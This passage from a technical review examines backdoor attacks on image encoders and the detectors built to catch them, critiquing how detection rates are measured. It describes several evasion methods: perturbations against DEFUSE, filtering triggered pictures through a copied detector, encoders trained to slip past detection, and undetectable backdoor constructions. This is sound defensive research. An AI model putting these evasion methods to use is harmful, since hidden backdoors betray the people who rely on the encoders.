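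DEFUSE's supplement reports a harder test, in which 1% of the data contained a trigger and each defence could delete at most 10% of the data. DEFUSE found 39.4% of the triggered pictures for *BadEncoder*, and the ASR after filtering was 87.9%, compared with 84.1% without a defence. For patch poisoning it found 43.8%, and the ASR fell only from 51.2% to 49.1%. It worked well against the patch attack on CLIP, finding 92.6% of the triggered pictures and reducing the ASR to zero. The test did not include DRUPE or CTRL.

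The designers then borrowed PatchSearch's last step, training a classifier using 10,000 clean pictures and the pictures that DEFUSE flagged as most suspicious. Recall rose to at least 99.8% for all four attacks tested, and the ASR fell to 0.1% or less.

Much of this improvement comes from the classifier. Adding it to PatchSearch's search raised recall from 23.1% to 98.3% for patch poisoning and from 27.9% to 99.9% for *BadEncoder*. It helped much less against BadCLIP and the patch attack on CLIP, where recall reached only 17.8% and 26.9%. DEFUSE's better initial ranking therefore matters most for CLIP encoders. The classifier also works better when the trigger looks the same in every picture, but INACTIVE's trigger varies between pictures.

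### Attacks aimed at DEFUSE

DEFUSE's designers tested an attacker who knows the generator, the suspect encoder and DINOv2, and can compute how each pixel affects the score. For each picture she looks for a perturbation δ that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\ \cos\big(\phi(x+\delta),\,\phi(\hat x_{\delta})\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le 16/255$$

where x̂_δ is the picture that the generator rebuilds from the perturbed input. The limit allows each pixel to change by up to 16 levels out of 255, twice what BLTO and BadVision allow. The attacker took 20 steps of 2 levels each, and the test covered 50 randomly chosen pictures.

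The attack lowered DEFUSE's AUC to 0.78. The defender then added random noise with a variance of 0.1 to the perturbed pictures, which raised the AUC to 0.90. But the attacker had optimised her perturbation without expecting the noise. She could have included random noise in the optimisation, a standard way to defeat such a defence.

The experiment measures how well the scores separate clean and triggered pictures, but not the attack success rate (ASR), the share of perturbed pictures that still reach the target class. The ASR matters because a perturbation can raise the score in two ways. It can change how DINOv2 represents the input, which leaves the backdoor working, or it can push the embedding back towards the picture's real content, in which case the picture evades the detector but the backdoor no longer works.

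An attacker might not need a perturbation. Stable Diffusion XL and DINOv2 are public, so she can fine-tune her own copy of the detector for the encoder she released and submit only triggered pictures that pass it. She wouldn't have to change the encoder, and because DEFUSE missed about 20% of DRUPE's triggered pictures and 25% of CTRL's, she wouldn't have to search for long. Her copy would differ from the defender's, though, and no one has published how often a picture that passes one copy also passes another.

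Another test put triggered pictures into the data used to fine-tune the generator. Even 30,000 of them, about 3.3% of the data, had little effect on detection. The DEFUSE paper suggests that the pretrained generator already links embeddings to natural pictures so strongly that it doesn't learn the false association. This resistance helps a defender whose auxiliary pictures come from the web, but the test doesn't cover an attacker who redesigns the encoder.

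### The Platonic Defense compares several encoders

*The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, posted June 2026) skips the rebuilding step and compares the suspect encoder's embedding of a picture with the embeddings that trusted encoders produce for it. The name comes from the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that large networks trained independently come to represent the world in similar ways. If a trusted encoder places a picture among ships and the suspect encoder places it among trucks, something is probably wrong.

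By default, the defence uses two outside models, DINOv2 and the image half of SigLIP2, a public image-text model. Different encoders use different coordinates, so their embeddings aren't directly comparable. A transformer network therefore converts the suspect embedding and the K reference embeddings into comparable vectors, u and v₁ to v_K, and computes an energy E from

$$-E=\frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\cos(u,v_k)+\beta$$

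where α and β are learned constants. Training lowers the energy when all the embeddings come from one picture and raises it when some come from other pictures. This requires clean, unlabelled pictures but no examples of the attack. At test time, a high energy marks an input as suspicious.

Chen and colleagues prove that, for an ideal energy function, mismatched embeddings have a higher average energy than matched ones, by at least the mutual information between the suspect embedding and the references. Mutual information measures how much can be learned about one from the other, so the result formalises the idea that encoders with much in common are easier to check against each other.

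But in the theorem, a "mismatched" suspect embedding is one that comes from a randomly chosen picture. The theorem doesn't cover a backdoor that sends triggered pictures to a class the attacker chooses. For example, a truck's embedding may fit a picture of a bus fairly well.

They also derive a bound for single pictures. If γ is the gap between the two average energies and κ describes how widely the energies vary, the chance of missing a mismatched picture is at most

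$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\gamma^2}{8\kappa^2}\right)$$

They note that κ² = (b − a)²/4 always works when the energy lies between a and b. But γ can't exceed b − a, so the exponent is never below −1/2 and the bound is never below 0.61. The corresponding lower bound on the AUC, one minus twice this value, is therefore negative, and every AUC satisfies it. The bound becomes useful only if the energies vary much less than their range allows, which has to be measured.

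### Results on seven attacks

Chen and colleagues tested the defence on ImageNet-1K with a DINO ViT-B/16 encoder. They report AUCs instead of separate detection and false-positive rates. The AUC averaged 0.94 over seven attacks. It appears to be 0.99 for both CTRL and DRUPE, and 0.84, the lowest value, for both *BadEncoder* and BLTO. The AUC averaged about 0.95 over two attacks on CLIP.

Oddly, the white-patch attack, which most detectors find easily, is one of the hardest here. The older detector Beatrix apparently did better on the same seven attacks, with an average AUC of 0.97, though it averaged only 0.59 on the CLIP attacks. Beatrix also seems to have detected DRUPE almost perfectly, whereas Tao and colleagues found that it flagged only 8% of DRUPE's triggered pictures. If Beatrix did detect DRUPE that well here, this version of DRUPE left traces that the original attack removes, and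 the 0.99 result may not carry over to the original.

The way the researchers planted the backdoors could explain this. They fine-tuned pretrained encoders on small poisoned datasets, with an extra loss term to preserve clean behaviour, even for attacks that normally only poison data. Without a defence, all seven attacks had ASRs above 94%, whereas CTRL's published ASRs on ImageNet-100 were below 40%. The tests therefore show how the defence handles strong backdoors, and it might do worse on weaker ones.

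A second network repairs suspect embeddings instead of flagging them, moving each one towards an embedding that fits the references. This lowered the average ASR from 99.2% to 3.4% and raised accuracy on triggered pictures from 0.6% to 66.5%. The repair worked least well against Noisy Alignment, where the ASR was still about 18% after repair.

Chen and colleagues also tried to repair embeddings with DeDe, by adjusting each embedding until the reconstruction error fell. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, one setting cut the ASR of *BadEncoder* from 100% to 22.5%, but clean accuracy fell from 88.4% to 47.4%, and accuracy on triggered pictures stayed at 0.1%. The reconstruction error can reveal that an embedding is wrong without showing how to correct it. In the same paper's detection tests, DeDe's average AUC was apparently 0.78. The two papers share their first author, so this result isn't a fully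 independent check on the DEFUSE retest.

### When the trusted encoders are wrong

To test an attacker who knows the defence, Chen and colleagues assume that she can corrupt some of the reference encoders. They used four references here and measured the ASR that remained after repair:

| Corrupted references | ASR after repair |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0% |
| DINOv2, AIMv2 or VLM2Vec alone | 0.0% |
| SigLIP2 alone | 25.7% |
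| DINOv2 and AIMv2 | 0.0% |
| DINOv2 and SigLIP2 | 70.3% |
| DINOv2, AIMv2 and VLM2Vec | 3.9% |
| DINOv2, SigLIP2 and VLM2Vec | 96.0% |
| All four | 100% |

The repair depends heavily on SigLIP2. It withstood three corrupted references when SigLIP2 was intact, but corrupting SigLIP2 alone let about a quarter of the attacks through. Adding references doesn't automatically make the defence safer, because the network can learn to rely mostly on one of them. The default setup uses only DINOv2 and SigLIP2 as references.

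This experiment shows how much damage corrupted references would do, but not what an attacker would have to give up to get past intact ones. It doesn't test the energy detector, and the attacker doesn't optimise a trigger or an encoder against the defence.

She also doesn't need to tamper with the references, since their weights are public and she can look for a trigger that misleads them too. BLTO's trigger changed the output of encoders that had never seen poisoned data, so a trigger can affect several networks at once. BLTO's low AUC is consistent with this explanation, but it is weak evidence because *BadEncoder* scored just as low with a simple patch. On ordinary adversarial attacks, which need no backdoor, the defence had an average AUC of only 0.76.

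### INACTIVE and attacks on the embedding itself

None of the three papers tests INACTIVE, though *The Platonic Defense* cites it. In principle, these detectors should be well suited to catching INACTIVE, because its triggered embeddings end up very close to those of the reference inputs, and rebuilding an image from such an embedding should produce a picture of the target class. DeDe might have more trouble than DEFUSE, because a faint trigger leaves almost all of the clean picture visible in the patches.

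The results on other invisible triggers only loosely support this expectation. CTRL was the hardest attack for DEFUSE and one of the two hardest for DeDe, but apparently one of the easiest for the Platonic Defense. BadCLIP also gave mixed results, and neither attack trains its encoder the way INACTIVE does.

A more serious threat would be an encoder trained to evade this whole approach. An embedding typically has 512 or more dimensions, but a linear classifier with ten classes depends on at most nine directions in that space, because only the differences between its ten class scores matter. An attacker could try to move the embeddings of triggered ship images just far enough along a few of those nine directions for the classifier to label them "truck", and leave the rest of each embedding unchanged. A generator might then still reconstruct a ship.

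She wouldn't know the customer's exact classifier, but classifiers trained on the same embeddings probably separate trucks from ships in similar ways. She could also train a copy of the detector and add its score to the encoder's objective, as Feng and colleagues did in their adaptive test of DECREE. The loss in ASR would show how strongly the two goals conflict, which neither DEFUSE's perturbations nor the corrupted references measure. The resulting embeddings might also be unlike those of any real picture, and then Beatrix could detect an attack that the newer detectors miss.

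### What the defender has to supply

DEFUSE and the Platonic Defense both require outside models that the defender trusts, such as DINOv2 and SigLIP2. She would normally download these from the same kind of public site as the suspect encoder. If she trusts them, she could build her classifier on one of them instead. Keeping the suspect encoder makes sense if it is better suited to her task, such as reading medical scans, or if many classifiers already depend on it. But a specialised encoder may have less in common with general-purpose ones, which would make comparing them less reliable.

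DEFUSE did fairly well in tests on specialised pictures. A generator fine-tuned on ImageNet caught 87% of triggered chest X-rays with a false-positive rate of 17%, and 97% of triggered skin-lesion pictures with a rate of 8%. On two sets of aerial photographs, it caught 80% with a false-positive rate of 2% and 89% with a rate of 10%. Clean pictures with several objects, crowded scenes or text tend to get low scores, so false alarms are likely to be more common among them. The best threshold varied between datasets, although a simple formula based on average DINOv2 similarity predicted much of the variation.

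DeDe needs suitable unlabelled pictures but no outside model. STL10 worked nearly as well as CIFAR10 for most encoders. For BadCLIP, switching from ImageNet to STL10 lowered the AUC from 0.925 to 0.798 in the balanced test but raised it from 0.903 to 0.936 when 1% of pictures contained the trigger. These opposite effects suggest that results vary considerably between runs.

All three methods need new training for each suspect encoder, because each encoder has its own embedding space. Training DeDe took about 71 minutes with 50,000 small images on one consumer graphics card. DEFUSE fine-tunes a much larger model on roughly 900,000 images. After training, DeDe needs only one pass through the encoder and its small decoder for each input. The Platonic Defense also has to run its two reference encoders and the comparison network.

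DEFUSE is the slowest to run because it generates a new picture for every input. Its main tests used 30 generation steps per picture, though 20 were enough for the best detection. This speed may be acceptable for checking a dataset once, but it is a serious drawback for a service that has to answer quickly.

DeDe, DEFUSE and the Platonic Defense check inputs, and like other such detectors, they cannot show that an encoder has no backdoor before it is used. A customer who runs 10,000 clean pictures through one of them learns its false-positive rate on those pictures, but not whether the encoder has a backdoor.

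## What a published detection rate measures

DECREE caught 99.1% of the backdoored encoders in its designers' main test and 0% in the DRUPE test. Both results can be true because each rate describes one set of encoders that one team made with particular attacks and settings. Whether a rate is any guide to an encoder from elsewhere depends on who ran the test, how many encoders it covered and which ones the researchers left out.

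### Who tested what

The table shows who has tested seven detectors against ten attacks. D stands for the detector's designers, A for the attack's designers, DA for a team with at least one person who worked on both, and T for anyone else. A dash means there seems to be no published test.

| Attack | DECREE | Beatrix | SSL-Cleanse | PatchSearch | DeDe | DEFUSE | Platonic Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
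| *BadEncoder* | D, T | D, T | T | T | D, T | D | D |
| Patch poisoning | D, T | T | D, T | DA, T | T | D | D |
| CTRL | D, T | T | D | – | D, T | D | D |
| DRUPE | DA, T | A, T | – | – | D, T | D | D |
| BLTO | A, T | T | A | – | T | D | D |
| Noisy Alignment | A | A | A | A | A | – | DA |
| INACTIVE | DA | A | – | – | – | – | – |
| DSBA | A | A | – | – | – | – | – |
| BadVision | A | – | – | – | – | – | – |
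| GhostEncoder | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |

Of the table's 70 cells, 28 are empty, mostly in the last four rows. The four attacks in those rows all use triggers that are hard to see. The attacks' own designers ran the few tests that exist, and nobody seems to have tried DeDe, DEFUSE or the Platonic Defense on any of the four.

Outsiders contributed to 19 cells. In 17 of these, the only outsiders appear to be the group behind Noisy Alignment, DEFUSE and the Platonic Defense. The DEFUSE team included all six people who worked on Noisy Alignment and all five who worked on the Platonic Defense. Their retests are useful, but they were promoting their own competing methods and had little reason to tune other people's detectors.

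### The same people on both sides

Five researchers (Tao, Feng, Shen, Ma and Zhang) worked on both DECREE and DRUPE. DRUPE's sixth designer, Zhenting Wang, later worked on INACTIVE with Ma. Two of PatchSearch's designers had also designed the patch poisoning that it was built to find.

The overlap between the DECREE and DRUPE teams makes it less likely that DECREE was run incorrectly, and it isn't a sign of bad faith. Security researchers ought to try to break their own detectors and publish the results. But the DRUPE result is not an independent replication, and a team can carry an assumption from one paper to the next.

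Feng and colleagues found that whole-image triggers borrowed from supervised attacks reached an ASR of only about 10%. Tao and colleagues cite this finding as their reason for using only patches in DRUPE. For a while, two papers therefore seemed to support the assumption that whole-image triggers fail against encoders, though only one had tested it. The DRUPE group later corrected the assumption when Wang and Ma helped to show in *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self supervised Learning* that invisible triggers work if the attacker designs them for encoders.

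### Ten encoders

Tao and colleagues tested DECREE on ten backdoored encoders per attack. If DECREE catches a share p of all encoders made in the same way, it catches ten out of ten with probability p¹⁰. The lower end of the exact 95% interval is the value of p at which this probability falls to 2.5%:

$$p^{10}=0.025\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx 0.69$$

A score of 10 out of 10 is compatible with a true detection rate from 69% to 100%, and a score of 0 out of 10 is compatible with a rate from 0% to 31%.

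The two intervals don't overlap, so ten encoders are enough to show that DECREE does much worse on DRUPE than on *BadEncoder*, but they are too few for finer comparisons. A detector that catches 9 out of 10 has an interval from 56% to almost 100%, so it can't be distinguished from one that catches all ten. For INACTIVE, DECREE missed all six encoders, which is consistent with a true detection rate of up to 46%.

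These intervals cover only chance variation between encoders made in the same way. All ten DRUPE encoders in this test came from CIFAR10 and had the same road sign as their target, so they are close to ten repetitions of one experiment. The six INACTIVE encoders are more varied, covering six combinations of training set and task, but one encoder per combination is too few to show how much repeating the training would change the score.

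A detection rate based on many pictures can look much more precise than it is. Beatrix flagged 80 of 1,000 triggered pictures from one DRUPE encoder (interval 6.4% to 9.9%) and 35 of 1,000 from another (interval 2.4% to 4.8%). The intervals don't overlap, so the two encoders probably differ by more than chance, and testing more pictures from the first would not have revealed this. *DEFUSE* has the same limitation, since it used thousands of pictures but lists one encoder per attack.

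The samples are small because backdoored encoders take a long time to train. Feng and colleagues cite a figure of 48 hours to create one by contrastive training, so training ten one after another would take 20 days.

### The false alarms in DECREE's main test

Feng and colleagues' own test is much larger. Their detector caught 330 of 333 backdoored encoders, which gives an interval of 97.4% to 99.8% for the detection rate. The false-positive rate is less certain, because 2 false alarms among 111 clean encoders give an interval of 0.2% to 6.4%.

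It is easy to count the same clean encoders more than once in the paper's main results, which list accuracy for 18 combinations of attack, encoder and target, and pair the same 111 clean encoders with each of the three targets. Adding up the columns would give 6 false alarms in 333 clean encoders. The rate would still be 1.8%, but the interval would shrink to between 0.7% and 3.9%, as though the researchers had trained three times as many clean encoders.

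Accuracy is below 100% in four of the 18 combinations, and three of these contain the same two false alarms. In the fourth, DECREE detected 9 of 12 backdoored encoders and flagged none of the 12 clean ones, so its accuracy is 87.5% but its detection rate is 75%.

Even the intervals from the correct counts are probably too narrow, because they are calculated as if every encoder were an independent sample. Feng and colleagues made their CLIP encoders by fine-tuning a model downloaded from OpenAI. Encoders fine-tuned from the same model are likely to resemble each other, so 24 clean ones may provide less information than 24 that different organisations trained from scratch.

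### If one encoder in a hundred has a backdoor

Three quarters of the encoders in that test had backdoors. A customer who scans encoders from a public site would presumably meet far fewer. Suppose that 1 in 100 is backdoored, and that DECREE performs exactly as it did in the test. Among 10,000 encoders, it would catch 99 of the 100 backdoored ones and wrongly flag about 178 of the 9,900 clean ones. The share of alarms that are true is

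$$\frac{0.01\times\frac{330}{333}}{0.01\times\frac{330}{333}+0.99\times\frac{2}{111}}\approx 0.36$$

Feng and colleagues do not report this result. It is calculated from their counts and assumes that 1% of encoders are backdoored. If 1 in 1,000 were backdoored, only about 5% of alarms would be true. The share of true alarms also depends heavily on the false-positive rate, which the test measured imprecisely. At a base rate of 1%, the share falls from about 82% to 14% as the false-positive rate rises from 0.2% to 6.4%, the two ends of its interval.

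A 36% chance of a backdoor is a good reason to investigate an encoder, because the chance was 1% before the scan, but it isn't enough to accuse the supplier. If a second detector that caught 90% of backdoored encoders and flagged 10% of clean ones also flagged this encoder, the chance would rise to 83%, but only if the two detectors made their mistakes independently. Two trigger-inversion methods might well flag the same unusual clean encoder.

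### An accuracy of 50% without any guessing

At its threshold of 0.1, DECREE classified all ten DRUPE encoders and all ten clean ones as clean, for an accuracy of 50%. Tao and colleagues liken this to random guessing, but guessing by coin toss would flag about five encoders in each group, and the chance of it flagging none of the twenty is less than one in a million.

Accuracy also depends on the proportion of encoders that have backdoors. If 1 encoder in 100 had a DRUPE backdoor, a detector that labeled every encoder clean would be 99% accurate but would miss every backdoor.

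The difference from guessing matters because consistent scores, unlike random ones, might contain information. Suppose the smallest patches for DRUPE encoders all covered 12% of the picture and those for clean encoders all covered 20%. DECREE would report the published counts, but moving the threshold to 15% would separate the two groups. If both groups had the same range of scores, no threshold would help. The published counts fit both possibilities, and the scores for the twenty encoders would show which is correct.

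### Which encoders get into the test

DECREE's main test required a clean accuracy above 70% in the downstream classifier, in addition to the 99% attack success rate rule for encoders with image targets. Feng and colleagues don't report how many encoders they discarded.

The ASR rule leaves out attacks that work fairly well, which the adaptive test suggests are the ones DECREE is most likely to miss. The headline rate therefore answers a narrower question than a customer would ask. If w is the share of working backdoors that would pass the 99% rule and d is the detection rate for the rest, the rate for all working backdoors is

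$$0.991\,w+d\,(1-w)$$

Nobody has measured w or d. If both were one half, DECREE would catch about 75% of working backdoors.

The fixed threshold, by contrast, makes DECREE look slightly worse than its scores allow. For the CLIP encoders alone, the area under the ROC curve was 1.000, so a different threshold would have caught the three backdoored encoders it missed, with no false alarms. Feng and colleagues describe 0.1 as a pre-defined value, which means they didn't choose it to improve their test results. A defender with enough clean encoders could do better by setting a threshold for each architecture.

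### DECREE and DeDe in another team's hands

*DEFUSE* includes the broadest recent retest of these detectors, from August 2026. The table compares its results for DECREE with the earlier ones. The last column assumes that half of the test pictures contained a trigger.

| Attack | Earlier result for DECREE | Triggered pictures flagged in the retest | Clean pictures flagged (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
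| *BadEncoder* | Caught 297 of 297 encoders | 0.1% | Below 1% |
| Patch attack on CLIP | Caught 33 of 36 encoders | 76.7% | 2% |
| CTRL | Missed | 56.9% | 37% |
| BLTO | Missed | 70.4% | 35% |
| DRUPE | Missed 10 of 10 encoders | 0.1% | Below 1% |

The two columns in the first row measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't by itself show a failure to replicate. DECREE gives one verdict per encoder, while the retest counts pictures, and the retest paper doesn't explain how its researchers converted one into the other. They also used a different training method, larger pictures and a different patch. Their *BadEncoder* encoder had an ASR of 84.1%, so Feng and colleagues would have excluded it from their own test.

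The retest therefore doesn't refute the 99.1%. It also adds little independent evidence that DRUPE evades DECREE. The retested version of DECREE scored 0.1% on DRUPE, but it also scored 0.1% on *BadEncoder*, so it would miss DRUPE even if DRUPE's special design had no effect. The evidence for evasion still comes mainly from the test by the team that built both DRUPE and DECREE.

The Noisy Alignment paper had also found that DECREE did no better than chance on *BadEncoder* with ImageNet-100 encoders. This could be a weakness of DECREE that didn't show up when its designers tested it on larger ImageNet encoders. But the same group ran both retests, so a problem in that group's code could equally explain both results.

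DeDe's results in the same retest show that a detection rate can be misleading by itself. DeDe flagged 96.2% of CTRL's triggered pictures, higher than the 87.2% in its own paper. However, its precision was 50.6%, which implies that it also flagged about 94% of the clean pictures.

*DEFUSE* also retests DBCL, a competing detector that looks for unusual density among CLIP embeddings. DBCL flagged 91.7% of triggered pictures for the patch attack on CLIP but only 47.6% for CTRL, about what chance would give. Its recall equals its precision in every row, which suggests that the threshold was set using the known number of triggered pictures, as in DeDe's own tests. This would have inflated DBCL's results.

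Encoders called "DRUPE" also seem to differ a lot in how easy they are to detect, judging by the conflicting Beatrix results from Chen and colleagues and from Tao and colleagues.

### Adaptive tests by a detector's own designers

A designer who tests her own detector against an adaptive attack has a conflict of interest, even if she is honest. She will probably stop when the attack fails, because she expected it to, while an attacker would keep trying.

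In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) studied thirteen defences that had appeared at leading machine-learning conferences. These defences were meant to protect classifiers from small malicious changes to the input, not from backdoors. The designers had tried to evaluate them with adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues got past all thirteen. Their advice includes keeping the attack simple, aiming it at the full defence, and checking that a better value of the attack's objective means a stronger attack.

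DECREE's adaptive test does poorly on the last two points. It penalises similarity among the embeddings of pictures that carry the attacker's own trigger, but DECREE has no access to that trigger and searches for any small patch that works. The penalty also keeps pushing the embeddings apart after they have spread out enough to evade detection, which lowers ASR without benefiting the attacker.

Later attacks, such as DRUPE and BadVision, were better designed. Feng and colleagues' adaptive attack lost 30 points of ASR in evading DECREE. With the same training set and task, DRUPE lost 2.4 points of ASR and 1.6 points of clean accuracy compared with *BadEncoder*. This suggests that most of the earlier loss came from the attack's poor design, not from evading DECREE.

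Attack designers have no more reason to build a strong detector than detector designers have to build a strong attack. Yet Tao and colleagues devised the "knowledgeable defenders" that failed against DRUPE, and INACTIVE's designers wrote the adaptive defence that they report defeating. The record of the thirteen defences suggests that outsiders would build stronger detectors and attacks.

### Whether any detector could pass

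Someone could object that this standard is unfair because every detector fails against an attacker with unlimited skill and resources, which makes DECREE's failure against DRUPE unsurprising.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives two constructions that make the premise rigorous. In the first, the backdoored model checks the input for a hidden digital signature and gives the attacker's answer if the signature is valid. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature, so a defender who can only query the model has no practical way to find an input on which it differs from the clean one. A defender who could read the weights might still notice the checking mechanism.

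The second construction resists detection even by a defender who has the weights and the training data. It applies to simple models that compute random features of the input and train only a final layer. The attacker tampers with the random numbers used to compute the features, and distinguishing them from untampered ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable.

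These proofs rule out an efficient detector that works on every model. They don't show that a backdoor can be hidden from every efficient detector in a large image encoder trained by contrastive learning, and none of the attacks in the table has such a proof. The proofs also apply to detectors that inspect the model. An input detector has additional information, because it receives the triggered image of a ship that the encoder embeds as a truck.

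The objection is right that no detector can guarantee it will catch every backdoor, but the attackers who escaped DECREE had limited capabilities. CTRL wasn't designed to evade it, and DRUPE's attacker has no more access than *BadEncoder*'s. Whatever cryptographic results imply about extraordinary attackers, a detector has a practical problem if it fails against an ordinary attacker with a better objective.

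A detection rate is really an average over a list of attacks. If attack i makes up a share wᵢ of the encoders and the detector catches a share dᵢ of those, its overall rate is

$$\sum_i w_i\,d_i$$

The researcher chooses the share of each attack in a test. Outside the test, attackers choose which attacks to use, and they can read the published results. By the DRUPE team's counts, DECREE would catch half of a population split evenly between *BadEncoder* and DRUPE. Once attackers know which half it catches, they can switch to DRUPE, which would push the rate towards the lowest dᵢ, zero. DECREE would still stop attackers who use old tools or don't check whether it detects their backdoors, and a scan takes only 20 seconds. But the 99.1% doesn't predict how many future backdoors it will stop.

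### What attack papers leave out

An attack paper's claim of evasion is no more trustworthy than a detector paper's claim of success. The attack's designers choose which detectors to test against, which settings to use and which encoders to report. An attack that every detector catches is also hard to publish, so successful evasions are overrepresented in the literature.

Two papers cite the lowest of several published results for earlier attacks. Tao and colleagues give CTRL's low ASR of 20.4% as one reason for not comparing DRUPE with it. Li and colleagues published nine main results for CTRL, ranging from 20.4% to 85.3%. *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self supervised Learning* says in its introduction that CTRL has an ASR of 61.9% on CIFAR10 and BLTO 84.6%, which are each attack's lowest of three published results on that dataset. The paper lists the other results later, so the researchers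 weren't hiding them.

The choice of detectors matters too. Evading Neural Cleanse, for example, proves little, because it usually misses even *BadEncoder*. A test needs a positive control, an attack that the detector is known to catch, run with the same code and data. Tao and colleagues included *BadEncoder* as a control for both Beatrix and DECREE, which makes their results much more convincing. The INACTIVE evaluation included this control for Beatrix but had none for DECREE. Its encoders passed DECREE's published threshold, with six scores above 0.1, but without a control, readers can't tell whether that copy of DECREE would have flagged any encoder.

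### What a credible evaluation would report

A credible test of an encoder scanner would start by reporting the raw score of every encoder, clean and backdoored. Readers could then calculate the false-positive and false-negative rates at any threshold and see whether a failure comes from the threshold or the method. The researchers should choose their own threshold using separate encoders and report the resulting counts and confidence intervals.

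A convincing evaluation of a detector would need many more clean encoders than most papers use. To show with 95% confidence that its false-positive rate is below 1%, a detector would have to test 299 clean encoders without flagging any. If that is too expensive, the paper can say that the rate is uncertain and work out how the uncertainty affects a customer who rarely encounters a backdoored encoder. Variety matters as much as number, so the encoders should differ in architecture and training data, and the backdoored ones should also differ in target and trigger. The paper should say which encoders share starting weights.

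The results should also include weak and moderate attacks. Detection rates at attack success rates of, say, 30%, 60% and 90% would be more useful than a single rate for encoders above 99%, and the number of discarded encoders is easy to report. For a detector that checks inputs, the equivalent is a test in which triggered images are rare, with results from several encoders per attack.

The adaptive test should show how much an attacker has to give up to evade the detector, by plotting ASR and clean accuracy against the detector's score with enough points near the threshold to find where evasion begins. Ideally, someone who wants to break the detector should design the attack. The detector's designers can make this easy by releasing their encoders along with their code. Doing so would also have settled most of the disagreements between the retests and the original papers.

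Attack papers should meet the same standard. They should support a claim of evasion with a positive control, scores from clean encoders of the same kind, and at least one attempt to adjust the detector to the new attack. DRUPE is missing only twenty mask sizes.
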